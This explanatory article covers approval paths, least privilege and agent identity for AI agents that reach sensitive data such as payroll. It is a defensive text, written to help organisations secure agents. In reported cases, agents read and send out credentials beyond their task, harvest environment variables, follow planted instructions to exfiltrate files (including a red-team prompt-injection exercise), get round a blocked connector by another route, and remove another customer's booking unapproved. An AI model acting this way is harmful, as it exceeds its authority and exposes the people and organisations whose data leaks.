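# Approving AI agents' access to sensitive data, and finding the accesses that were never approved

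## What an approval path is, and what changes when an AI agent does the asking

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through tools such as database queries, e-mail and file systems. Organisations use agents for bookkeeping, customer support and software development, which often involve salaries, patient files, passwords or source code. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may read or change what. Within it, an approval path is the defined route by which an agent can request access and get a decision from a person or system authorised to make it.

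Suppose a finance analyst tells an agent to compare pay across the company's four regions. The agent runs under the analyst's own account, which can read the payroll table because an administrator granted it access two years earlier, so that the analyst could help close the books for one quarter, and nobody removed it. The agent lists the tables it can reach, finds payroll and reads all 4,200 rows, including names and bank details, although a small summary table of average pay by region would have been enough. The database allowed this because the account had permission, but nobody decided that the agent should read the table. The analyst never mentioned it and may not know that the agent opened it, and the head of payroll, who is responsible for it, never heard of the task.

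The set-up is an ordinary one. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe running agents under a user's local account as a common model, and warn that such an agent may act without the user's full understanding or consent. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers, who placed permission frameworks for agents third among the field's most important tasks. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells agent oversight tools, as the paper discloses.)

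### The basic terms

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out much of the vocabulary. *Authentication* verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. *Authorization* gives a principal access to certain information. A *principal* is the entity that holds the access and is therefore accountable for its use. A *permission* is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. In the payroll case, authentication succeeded and the analyst's account had permission. But because that account was the principal, the analyst is accountable on paper for a choice the agent made.

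A *grant* is an agent's authority for a task, limited to certain resources, operations and a period of time. It can be as narrow as read-only access to specific rows, an example from *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). The payroll agent instead had the analyst's *standing access*, meaning permission that stays in force whether or not a task needs it.

For some data, having permission should not be enough to get access. A *sensitive resource* is data or a system whose owner has decided that access needs a recorded reason and decision. An *approval* is the recorded decision to allow a stated access, made by a person or by a rule that an accountable owner has adopted. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) uses "approval" more narrowly, to mean an explicit confirmation by a user or designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands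 a grant.

The two senses of "approval" give different counts. Suppose payroll data was read 1,000 times in a month. A reviewer confirmed 40 of those reads individually, 940 fell under a written rule from the head of payroll that lets a scheduled agent read pay by region every night, and 20 had neither. In the broad sense, 980 reads were approved. In Zhou and Zhang's sense, only 40 were, and the 940 were authorized but not approved. Both usages are reasonable, but a figure for "unapproved accesses" means little unless the reader knows which one it uses.

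The administrator's command two years ago was a decision about a person and a quarter's accounts, so it did not approve the agent's read. The read would be covered if the head of payroll had adopted a rule that analysts may read the table for pay studies, themselves or through agents. Without a record of such a rule, the permission is evidence only that the agent could read the table.

Saltzer and Schroeder described something close to an approval path, which they called a "prescript". It is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and it gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. In their example, an airline lets its reservation clerks book and cancel seats for passengers whose names they can supply, but does not let them print a full passenger list. When the police ask for the list, the clerk cannot produce it, so the request has to go to the right level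 of management. The refusal works because it leads to someone who can approve the request. An agent that receives "permission denied" and has nowhere to send a request has no approval path.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the privileges its job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it also leaves auditors fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. For an agent, a single yes or no on a whole table is too coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the call may contain (the object, the recipient, the amount), how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much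 authority a sub-agent receives. The pay comparison needed a database tool, but it did not need that table, let alone the bank details.

Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorised, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For agents, this is the job of an *access check*, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each operation. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The same fault appears half a century later in a scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An organisation gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes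 over a scheduling component, and the agent, still relying on cached decisions, can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Complete mediation alone would not have stopped the payroll read, because an access check based only on the account's permissions would have checked and allowed every one of the agent's queries. To catch the read, the access check must also take into account what somebody approved for the task.

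### Why agents strain both principles

NIST points out that many of these problems have affected identity management for decades, and stale permissions and shared passwords do predate agents. But agents change who decides the steps in a task. When a programmer writes a monthly pay report, a reviewer can read the code and see which tables it will open. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based on its instructions and whatever it reads along the way. Zhou and Zhang trace three difficulties to this.

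**An agent's plan is incomplete when someone grants it authority.** The agent may discover a table or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore calls it impractical to govern agents with methods that assume a predefined set of states. Even a finished plan is only one of several that would work. Let *G* be the permissions in the agent's current grant and *A*(π) the permissions that a plan π needs. Zhou and Zhang say that, among the plans that do the job well enough, the agent should look for one with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, meaning that the grant covers everything the plan needs. One plan for the pay comparison reads the regional summary; another reads payroll. If the grant covers only the summary, only the first plan fits. If it covers everything the analyst's account can do, both fit, so Zhou and Zhang would also have the agent weigh how much access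 and disclosure each plan involves. Trimming permissions after the agent has chosen the payroll plan does not help, because that plan needs payroll even though the task does not.

Unless prompted otherwise, agents often choose tools with more privilege than they need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this in over 30% of cases. They add that a broad grant leaves spare authority for an attacker's instruction to use, while a narrow one sends users many requests, and they are likely to approve broad increases just to get on with their work. Standards bodies have not settled the matter. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to establish least privilege for an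 agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the replies, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives the status as soliciting comments.

**Text can influence an agent without having any authority over it.** Suppose the agent finds a note in a shared spreadsheet that reads "HR has cleared full payroll access for this project." Even if the note is true, it is only a reason to look for the approval, because whoever wrote it may have had no right to give one. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent must send a report to a partner. The agent may find in a trusted directory that the partner's contact is Alice, which settles a detail the grant left open. If a retrieved document includes a request to copy in Bob, that is a proposal for a new disclosure, which the grant does not cover.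 Restricting the format of the text doesn't remove the problem. If a workflow checks whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" from a source without authority to approve the release can still lead to confidential data being sent outside the organization.

The person instructing an agent may also lack the authority to do what they ask of it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", where someone with little authority gets a result through a program that has more.

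**An agent can go on using data after its approval has expired.** Suppose the head of payroll approves access until Friday evening. The agent's query might time out on Friday afternoon and be retried on Saturday, or a sub-agent might still be working the following week from an extract the agent saved on Friday. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar problem in 1975. If an owner withdraws access while someone is using a file, letting the user finish may expose the data, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. Agents create more of these problems because they delegate, queue and retry work. Zhou and Zhang show how an approval for one purchase can lead to two, when an agent passes the job to two sub-agents and each stays within its own limit of one. Withdrawing access can prevent the next read, but it can't recall data that a recipient already has.

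### Six outcomes an audit must tell apart

An *unapproved access* is an access to a sensitive resource without a valid approval covering it at that moment. Several different failures fit this definition, and an auditor has to tell them apart to know what to repair. In the first three rows below, the head of payroll approves a request at 09:00 on Monday that lets the agent read the salary and region columns for the North and South offices until 17:00. In the last three, the auditor finds no such approval.

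| Outcome | What the auditor finds | In the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by a valid approval | An approval in force at that moment allows this access | At 10:15 the agent reads salaries for North |
| Approved too late or already expired | The approval came after the access, or had lapsed before it | The agent makes the same read at 08:50, or at 18:20 |
| Outside the approved scope | An approval was in force, but the access went beyond it | At 10:20 the agent reads bank details |
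| Skipped path | A route for asking existed, and the agent did not use it | Payroll takes requests from agents; this agent sent none |
| Missing path | The access was possible, but no route for asking existed | Payroll has no way for an agent to ask |
| Cannot be determined | The records do not settle the matter | The log names the analyst's account and nothing else |

Many real cases may start in the last row. In the opening example, a log that records only the account name doesn't show whether the analyst or the agent ran the query. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same effect in a scenario where an attacker works through a trusted procurement agent. The audit logs look legitimate, and the attack is detected late. Recording such an access as "approved" because nothing looks wrong, or as "unapproved" because nothing proves it was approved, would be a guess.

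Zhou and Zhang propose a related split for benchmarks to measure how well the controls work. It separates requests that the system blocked, violations that went through, and permitted plans that the system wrongly refused. Of these, a search of completed accesses will find only the violations, and for each one the auditor also needs to ask whether the agent had any way to request permission.

An access can lack approval because the agent skipped an approval path or because no path existed. If the agent skipped a path, it broke a rule the organisation had already set, and somebody has to find out why the access check let it through and why it never sent a request. If no path existed, there was no rule to follow, and the fix is to name an owner and create a path. Suppose an audit finds 100 accesses with no approval of any kind, and 70 of them are reads of two tables that have no approval path.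 Reminding staff and agents to file requests would do nothing about those 70, but creating a path for each table might deal with all of them.

If payroll's request form requires a human login and an agent cannot pass its request to a person, that agent has no approval path, even if the policy document describes one. The path must also lead to someone entitled to approve the request. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Asking the user first would have been better than not asking, but the user had no authority over another customer's place on the list, so the assistant would have needed a way to ask the gym.

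Missing approval paths are to be expected. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that some objects in any large system will get too little thought, so they recommended refusing access by default. Under that default, people notice a missing path because the agent stops and someone complains. If the agent has standing access like the analyst's, it reads the table, and the gap may go unnoticed in normal use. But when an agent is refused and has no way to ask for access, its user has a reason to lend it a broader account. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials with agents in consumer services until the secure path is also the easy one, and an analyst with a deadline has much the same incentive.

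## Deciding which accesses need approval, and giving each agent its own identity

An organisation can find missing approval paths without waiting for an audit if it lists its sensitive resources, who decides on access to each one, and the agents it runs. It can then check each agent against each resource to see where the agent would have nobody to ask for approval. Most of the effort goes into making the lists accurate.

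### Sensitive resources and their owners

The inventory starts with the systems everybody already regards as sensitive, such as the payroll table, patient files and source code. Each entry needs an owner who is responsible for the data, often someone other than the person who runs the software. A database team can explain how to query the payroll table, but the head of payroll decides who may see salaries.

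Each owner also needs a deputy. If the head of payroll is away on 30 of 250 working days, nobody can decide requests on 12% of working days. If a deputy is away equally often, at unrelated times, both are absent on about 1.4% of working days, or three to four days a year. They can avoid this by not taking leave together. The deputy also decides the owner's own requests.

Some evidence supports leaving decisions with the people closest to a system. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large cloud provider controls more than 20 agents that work on its network. Each tool's team keeps the tool's access policy in a file, and a reviewer has to agree to any change. After the company replaced a central policy with this arrangement, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to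 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other improvements may have helped. Malik and colleagues also concede that the arrangement depends on tool teams knowing enough about security to write correct policies.

A list of systems will miss the places where secrets have ended up by accident. NIST notes that people often leave API keys and tokens, which let programs into services, unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case based on an account from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product detected it. A quality assurance engineer told an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing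 code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the HR system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service. When it later came across a fresh copy of the project without the file, it instead fetched all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and exposed more passwords.

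Somebody had arguably approved using the GitLab token, since the project's instructions pointed to it. That person may have had no authority over the HR system's token, and whoever did may not have known it was in the file. A better fix than deleting the file is to keep the secrets in a vault that releases only the GitLab token for this job. Deletion would not have solved the problem, because the assistant still needed a token and went looking for one elsewhere. TechRadar recommends both vaults and approved access routes, on the grounds that employees may get around restrictions if they have no alternative.

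The inventory therefore needs an entry for every place where a secret is stored, as well as for the system it gives access to. NordLayer's configuration file would be one entry with up to four owners. Environment variables should have entries too, because GitLab's agents can read all of those in a user's shell session except three named tokens, according to its *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*.

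ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a security practitioner's blog post, points out that people accumulate access to shared sites over years of projects and team changes. They never use most of this access because they don't know the sites exist, but an AI search tool can find files on those sites on its first day. The post recommends checking who can read what before connecting the tool. The results can also be used to fill in the inventory.

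### Sorting accesses into tiers

After the inventory, each owner decides how much scrutiny an access needs. The tiers of scrutiny apply to individual accesses rather than whole resources, because one payroll system can hold data that belongs in several tiers.

| Tier | Who decides | Payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by rule | The owner, once, in advance | Reading average pay by region |
| One approver | The owner or deputy, for each request | Reading individual salaries for a pay study |
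| Two approvers | The owner and someone outside the owner's team | Reading bank details |
| Never | The owner, once, in advance | Reading the database administrator's password |

The password is in a stricter tier than the bank details because an agent hardly ever needs to see a password, since a separate component can log in for it. This is so even though a company can change a password in minutes and can't ask 4,200 employees to change banks. "Never" suits an access when the agent can do the job in a less revealing way. The refusal should include that alternative and who can change the rule, or people will look for a way round it.

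The tier decided by rule keeps the other tiers manageable. Suppose agents make 300 sensitive accesses a week, and each decision takes a person three minutes. If every access needs one approver, decisions take 15 hours a week. If rules cover 270 accesses, 24 need one approver, 5 need two and 1 is refused automatically, people make 34 decisions, which take 1.7 hours.

Malik and colleagues divide access into three tiers. Agents have standing access for reading and diagnostics. Configuration changes need elevated access, which lasts at most eight hours, and an agent can make them only through a "playbook", a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Changes to production systems need approval from several people for each operation, and an agent cannot start the request.

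The scheme suits network devices, where one wrong setting can cause an outage across a region, so it makes sense to be strictest about changes. Over eight months the company recorded no unauthorised writes, and the system blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges. The paper gives no comparable figure for unauthorised reads. If the company applied the same tiers to payroll, reading bank details would count as an ordinary read, and an agent with the right role could do it indefinitely without asking anyone. Malik and colleagues warn that an agent with an unrestricted right to query devices could map the entire network, and the paper's finer limits on particular functions and values could narrow what an agent can read. But those limits don't give the agent a way to ask someone for more access.

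The ban on agents starting requests is also too strict for sensitive data. Malik and colleagues justify it by saying that an unpredictable actor should never authorise its own high-risk operations, but an agent that asks two people for permission is not authorising itself. If the agent can't ask, someone has to notice the need and ask on its behalf. Playbooks, however, also work well for reading data. Payroll could offer a reviewed query that calculates average pay by region and returns four numbers, so that the agent never opens the table.

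Joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, and announced on 1 May by the US cyber agency CISA (2026), goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that puts the whole inventory in the "never" tier. An organisation whose agents already read payroll has departed from this advice, but it can still have system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval, as the guidance also recommends.

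### Why "ask before writing" suits sensitive data badly

Many agent products come with a simpler rule, in which the agent can read freely but must ask before it changes something. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that its coding agent, Claude Code, launched with reads allowed but needed the user's approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, describes agents that teams share in ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack. Actions that can write need human approval by default, but the document states no such default for reads. Administrators can control which read actions are available in apps that support this, and can restrict the values an action accepts. Customers may therefore be able to limit reads, but they have to set those limits themselves.

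There are good reasons to let agents read without approval by default. Agents read constantly, so a prompt for every file would make them impractical to use. Reading also can't destroy work the way a bad write can. Anthropic says organisations can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

However, reading confidential data can itself cause harm, and a backup can undo many bad writes but not a disclosure. In the payroll case, an agent under this default would read 4,200 rows of the table without approval, then ask the analyst for permission only to save a chart, which is the harmless step.

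In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The set-up steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it to an outside address. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude did all of this 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so to the model's own defences it looked like any other request. Anthropic concluded that the reliable protection was to block the outgoing message and keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

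Blocking outgoing traffic would not have been enough in NordLayer's case, because the assistant sent the passwords to the AI service it was working through. An agent with a remote model needs that connection, so once it has read a file, the contents have normally left the machine.

Microsoft describes how assuming that read access is safe can lead a team to give an agent more access than it intended. The team starts with a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use seems harmless. When the work expands and the agent also needs to write, the team adds permissions without rethinking the role.

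A better default is to refuse any read of data in the inventory unless a rule or an approval covers it, and to allow all other reads. Refusing by default need not stop much legitimate work. Malik and colleagues report that their system, which denies anything its policies don't mention, wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. They count 450 agent operations a day, so that would be one or two wrongly blocked each day. Payroll policies might be harder to write than network ones, so another organisation should measure its own rate before relying on theirs.

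### Tying the rule to the effect

Suppose the company requires approval for every call to a tool named `payroll_query`. The agent might still get the same salaries without approval by using a general database tool, running a shell command, searching shared drives, or opening an extract that somebody saved earlier.

NordLayer describes a real case in which a company's official connection between its AI assistant and Confluence, a documentation platform, appeared to block some internal pages. An employee asked the assistant whether an API token might offer another route, and the token worked. The company had restricted only the connection, so the pages were still open to anyone who reached them another way.

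Access control usually checks one request at a time, but a series of permitted requests can still carry data out of a company. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that takes an agent's earlier actions into account. An agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even things it could otherwise send. The design similarly limits the effect of malicious instructions hidden in a document. It blocks the resulting plan if the plan needs authority the agent doesn't have, without trying to recognise the instructions themselves.

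For an owner, this means writing rules about outcomes, such as "an agent sees individual salaries" or "salary data leaves the company", whichever tool is used. Microsoft's advice to set separate limits on an agent's reading, writing, exporting and administering is a good start. Suppose the pay agent reads salaries for the North office at 10:15 with the head of payroll's approval, then tries to e-mail a file to a consultant at 11:00. Rules that cover only tools may allow both steps, because payroll approved the read and anyone may use e-mail. A rule about salary data leaving the company would hold the e-mail until someone decides whether to allow it.

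Anthropic had the same problem with network addresses. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account, and the check allowed it because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, which in effect checks whose account will receive the data as well as the address.

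Rules about effects are harder to enforce. The access check has to keep a record of what each session has read, but most policy engines evaluate each request separately. It also has to detect salary data in Friday's extract, so somebody must label the extract or store it somewhere the check covers. And it will block some harmless actions, for instance when an agent that looked up one salary tries to send a supplier a lunch invitation. In Tallam's tests, the core of the policy engine reached each decision in under ten microseconds, so speed is probably not the obstacle. But Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents, so nobody knows how many leaks it would catch or how much harmless work it would delay or block.

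The software that enforces a rule must still use names somewhere. One policy in Malik and colleagues' paper blocks updates to any environment whose name begins with "prod-", so it would not block updates to a production system called "live-payroll". They acknowledge that text matching can't express every restriction. The owner should first write down the effect, then list the tools and names that can produce it, and put the check at the database itself where possible.

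### Whose account the agent uses

An access check can apply different rules to different agents only if it can distinguish them. Each of the three common arrangements leaves different evidence of the same payroll read.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it inherit its user's permissions, as the pay agent did. This needs no setup, but the agent also gets any forgotten permissions. ad-cloud-sec examined a connector that lets Claude search Microsoft 365. The connector can read only what is allowed by both the permissions the organisation gave it and those of the person who signs in. For an ordinary employee, that means the files the employee can already open. For an administrator of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, it means nearly every file in the company in most set-ups, but not other people's e-mail.

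When the author reported this, Anthropic replied that the connector only reflects access the administrator already has. The author accepts that the connector works as designed but objects that Anthropic's security guide did not warn buyers. The objection has some force, because a search that used to require deliberate steps in an administrator's tool now takes one sentence. The new kind of search also leaves weaker evidence. Microsoft's legal discovery tool records which case a formal search belongs to, whereas a search through Claude appears as a call from the connector, and an administrator reading a colleague's files looks the same as an employee doing a routine search. In the payroll case, the log showed only the analyst's account.

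A shared service account, which belongs to no person and serves several agents, at least shows that software read the data. It also lets agents work at night, or in places where users can't sign in one by one. When OpenAI's agents run in Slack, they generally use a shared connection, or one that belongs to the agent or its builder, because Slack cannot pause a run to check each person's identity. Someone in the channel may therefore get an answer drawn from data they could not open themselves.

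Sharing an account also widens what each agent can reach. If six agents share one account and each needs three different tables, the account needs access to all 18, so every agent can read 15 tables it doesn't need. The log records the account but not the agent or the person it was working for. If one agent misbehaves, shutting down the account stops all six. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes it slow to withdraw access.

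The third arrangement gives each agent its own identity with little standing access, and adds just-in-time access when a task needs more. Microsoft recommends keeping the identity stable, with a named owner and a stated purpose, and putting the time limit on the extra permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate wants each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a trusted register. Systems should refuse any agent missing from the register, and operators should regularly compare the register with the agents running.

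An agent with its own identity still acts for a user, so the access check should identify that user too. Malik and colleagues combine the user's identity, the agent's identity and the circumstances of the task. If *U* is what the user may access, *A* is what the agent's role allows and *C* is what the task allows, the agent can access only *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*, which is what all three allow. If the analyst can read 40 tables, the agent's role covers 6 of them, and the task allows 2 of those 6, the agent can read only those 2. The same limit applies if an administrator with access to every table starts the agent on the same task. If *C* only restricts access to office hours, the agent may still be able to read payroll data through the analyst's old permission, so *C* has to include the owner's rule or approval. The log can then record that the pay agent read the table for the analyst under a particular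 approval.

This takes staff time, because the organisation must keep the register up to date, find an owner for every agent, issue and replace credentials, and answer requests for extra access. Another drawback, which Malik and colleagues mention, is that the user needs an active session, so an agent may be unable to act on a fault at night. A rule from the resource's owner could cover scheduled work if the system lets the agent run without a user.

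In October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an accountable identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. It had already finalised guidelines in September on protecting the tokens that carry access from one system to another (NIST, 2026). Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine, which gets a limited session token that Anthropic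 can cancel without affecting the user's own access.

### Reducing standing access

Giving an agent its own identity does little good if the old permissions stay in place. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives no figures for the size of the cut.

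An organisation can measure its progress in account-hours, the number of accounts multiplied by the hours for which each has access. Fifty accounts with standing access to payroll add up to 36,000 account-hours in a 30-day month. Replacing them with 120 temporary permissions of two hours each reduces the total to 240. Microsoft notes that temporary access with no mechanism for ending it becomes permanent in practice. If five of those permissions begin at the start of the month and never expire, they add almost 3,600 account-hours, about fifteen times the planned total. The measure covers only time, and an agent with two hours' access to the whole payroll table can still read every row.

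### A table of paths

Once the organisation has settled the resources, tiers and agents, it can put them in one table. This one covers the analyst's pay agent, an agent that produces a nightly pay report, and a coding agent that reviews software changes.

| Resource | Pay agent | Nightly report agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay by region | Allowed by rule | Allowed by rule | Refused; contact head of payroll |
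| Individual salaries | Ask head of payroll | Allowed by rule during the nightly run | Refused; contact head of payroll |
| Bank details | Ask head of payroll and finance director | Refused; contact head of payroll | Refused; contact head of payroll |
| GitLab token | Refused; contact head of engineering | Refused; contact head of engineering | Allowed by rule, through the vault |
| HR system token | Refused; contact HR systems manager | Refused; contact HR systems manager | Refused; contact HR systems manager |

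A refusal counts as a path here because an owner made the decision and the agent or its user knows whom to contact about it. An empty cell means nobody has decided. The bottom row might well have been blank or missing in a first draft until someone searched the configuration files and found the HR token. The company can then name an owner and fill in the row before any agent reads the token.

A large organisation can't fill in every combination of agent and resource by hand. With 200 resources and 30 agents there are 6,000 cells, but sorting the resources into 12 classes and the agents into 5 kinds reduces them to 60. The classes have to be narrow enough for one answer to suit everything in them. If "payroll data" were a single class, a rule that lets an agent read average pay would also let it read bank details.

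## From request to expiry: how one approval should work

In the table of paths, the pay agent's entry for individual salaries is "Ask head of payroll". That entry needs a procedure that an agent can start by itself and that removes the access at the end.

Suppose that on Monday morning the analyst asks the pay agent whether a few high earners explain the pay gap between the North and South offices. The agent may read regional averages by rule, but averages can't answer this question. It needs the salary and region columns for the two offices, which account for 2,100 of the payroll table's 4,200 rows. The day should go roughly like this:

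| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:40 | The access check refuses the agent's query and tells it how to ask |
| 08:41 | The agent files a request, and the system saves its run |
| 08:55 | The head of payroll opens the request and sees the exact operation |
| 09:00 | The head of payroll approves one read for each office, and the system issues a permit valid until 17:00 |
| 10:15 | The analyst logs back in and the run resumes; the access check tests the permit and allows the North read |
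| 10:40 | The same check allows the South read |
| 17:00 | The permit expires, and the system closes anything the agent opened with it |

### The refusal and the request

An access check that answers only "permission denied" leaves the agent to guess what it lacks, although the check can usually work that out. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a system in which each permission pairs a resource with an action such as reading. Applications arrange their resources in a tree, so a calendar permission can cover a year, a month or a single day. When the agent makes a call, the system lists what the call needs and subtracts each permission the agent holds:

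remaining = need − have

The call goes ahead only if no unmet need remains. The pay agent needs salaries for North and South but has permission only for averages, so both needs remain. If an earlier approval had covered North's salaries, the agent could ask for South's alone. Each application supplies its own subtraction rule, and Sharma and Grossman assume that the rule never counts an unmet need as met. If payroll's rule treated permission for averages as covering the salaries used to calculate them, the check would let the query through.

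Asking for the remainder is consistent with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when needed, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes.

Sometimes there is no single smallest request. The agent could read the 2,100 salaries itself, or an outside statistics firm could analyse them and return a chart. Neither plan is a smaller version of the other, because they show the salaries to different parties. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a cost model to choose permissions for an agent's plan. Here, that would leave the choice between plans to the model's weights, when the head of payroll should make it. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting the workable plans with their trade-offs, which a request form can do by listing both plans.

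The request itself needs eight fields.

| Field | In this request | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The pay agent | Any other agent can use the approval |
| Person it acts for | The analyst | A colleague with no business in payroll can start the same agent and get the salaries |
| Resource | The payroll table | The system can't tell whose decision it is |
| Columns and records | Salary and region, for North and South | Approval for a pay study also opens everyone's bank details |
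| Operation | Read | The agent can change a salary as well as look at it |
| Recipient | The analyst | The agent can e-mail the salaries to a consultant |
| Purpose | Explaining the gap between two offices | The approver can't judge whether less data would do |
| Duration | Until 17:00 on Monday | The permission turns into standing access |

If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company is also a recipient, and the form should name it.

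Published designs include most of these fields. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without holding them. It describes an approved operation by its type, target and scope, who may carry it out, who receives any secret it releases, when it expires and how many times it may run. The number of uses is worth adding to the payroll form, because a time limit alone would let the agent reread the salaries all day. *SUDP* has no separate field for purpose, but *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) includes purpose, along with the person who benefits.

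Purpose is the hardest field to enforce. Software can stop a read at the South office, but it can't verify that the analyst is studying a pay gap. The approver still needs to know the purpose, so the form should show who stated it. The system can fill in the agent, the person, the table and the columns from the refused query, and mark the purpose as the agent's account. Otherwise, the spreadsheet note saying that HR had cleared payroll access could be presented to the head of payroll as an established fact.

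While the request waits, the system should save the agent's plan, its results so far and the exact query it wants to run. If the agent had to start again after approval, it might choose a different plan and write a query that differs from the one the head of payroll approved. The saved run should contain no passwords, and it needs the same protection as the data in it. Meanwhile, the agent can do the parts of the job that need no approval. When the run resumes, the system should check that the task is still valid. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a queued message that becomes invalid because a contact has changed or an approval has been withdrawn. If the analyst dropped the question at 09:30, the agent should not use the permit.

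### What the approver sees and signs

Here the approver is the head of payroll, though for other accesses it could be a rule or someone else with authority over the data. The approver needs to see the exact operation, which in this case is to read two columns, for two offices, once each, by 17:00. A summary by the agent, such as "routine salary check", isn't enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the user intended, and a harmless-sounding summary could hide the excess. Yu and colleagues therefore require the approver's own trusted software to display the operation in full.

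They then tie the approval to that operation with a digital signature. Call the operation *o*. A hash function, *H*, turns it into a short fingerprint, *H*(*o*), and changing even one column name produces a different fingerprint. The component that holds the passwords, called the custodian, supplies a random value *r* that works only once. The approver's device, which might be a security key, signs

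β = *H*(label ‖ *r* ‖ *H*(*o*))

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end and the label marks what the signature is for. Before accepting the approval, the custodian calculates β again from the operation it has received and compares it with the signature. If somebody has added the bank-details column since the approver looked, the signature doesn't match and the custodian refuses. This works only if both sides write the operation down in exactly the same format. With a sloppy format, two different operations could have the same fingerprint.

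Under the protocol, the custodian issues *r* when the agent asks, and *r* lasts only minutes, so it can expire before a busy approver decides. The payroll request waited 19 minutes, so an *r* valid for ten minutes would have expired before the decision. Issuing *r* when the head of payroll opens the request would avoid this.

The head of payroll can approve the request, refuse it or offer narrower access. Approving only North creates a different operation, which needs its own signature. Related operations can share one signature because the protocol accepts a signed list, so the head of payroll doesn't have to handle a separate request for South. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping requests this way. They also recommend telling the approver what extra access each request would give and whether a less intrusive option exists.

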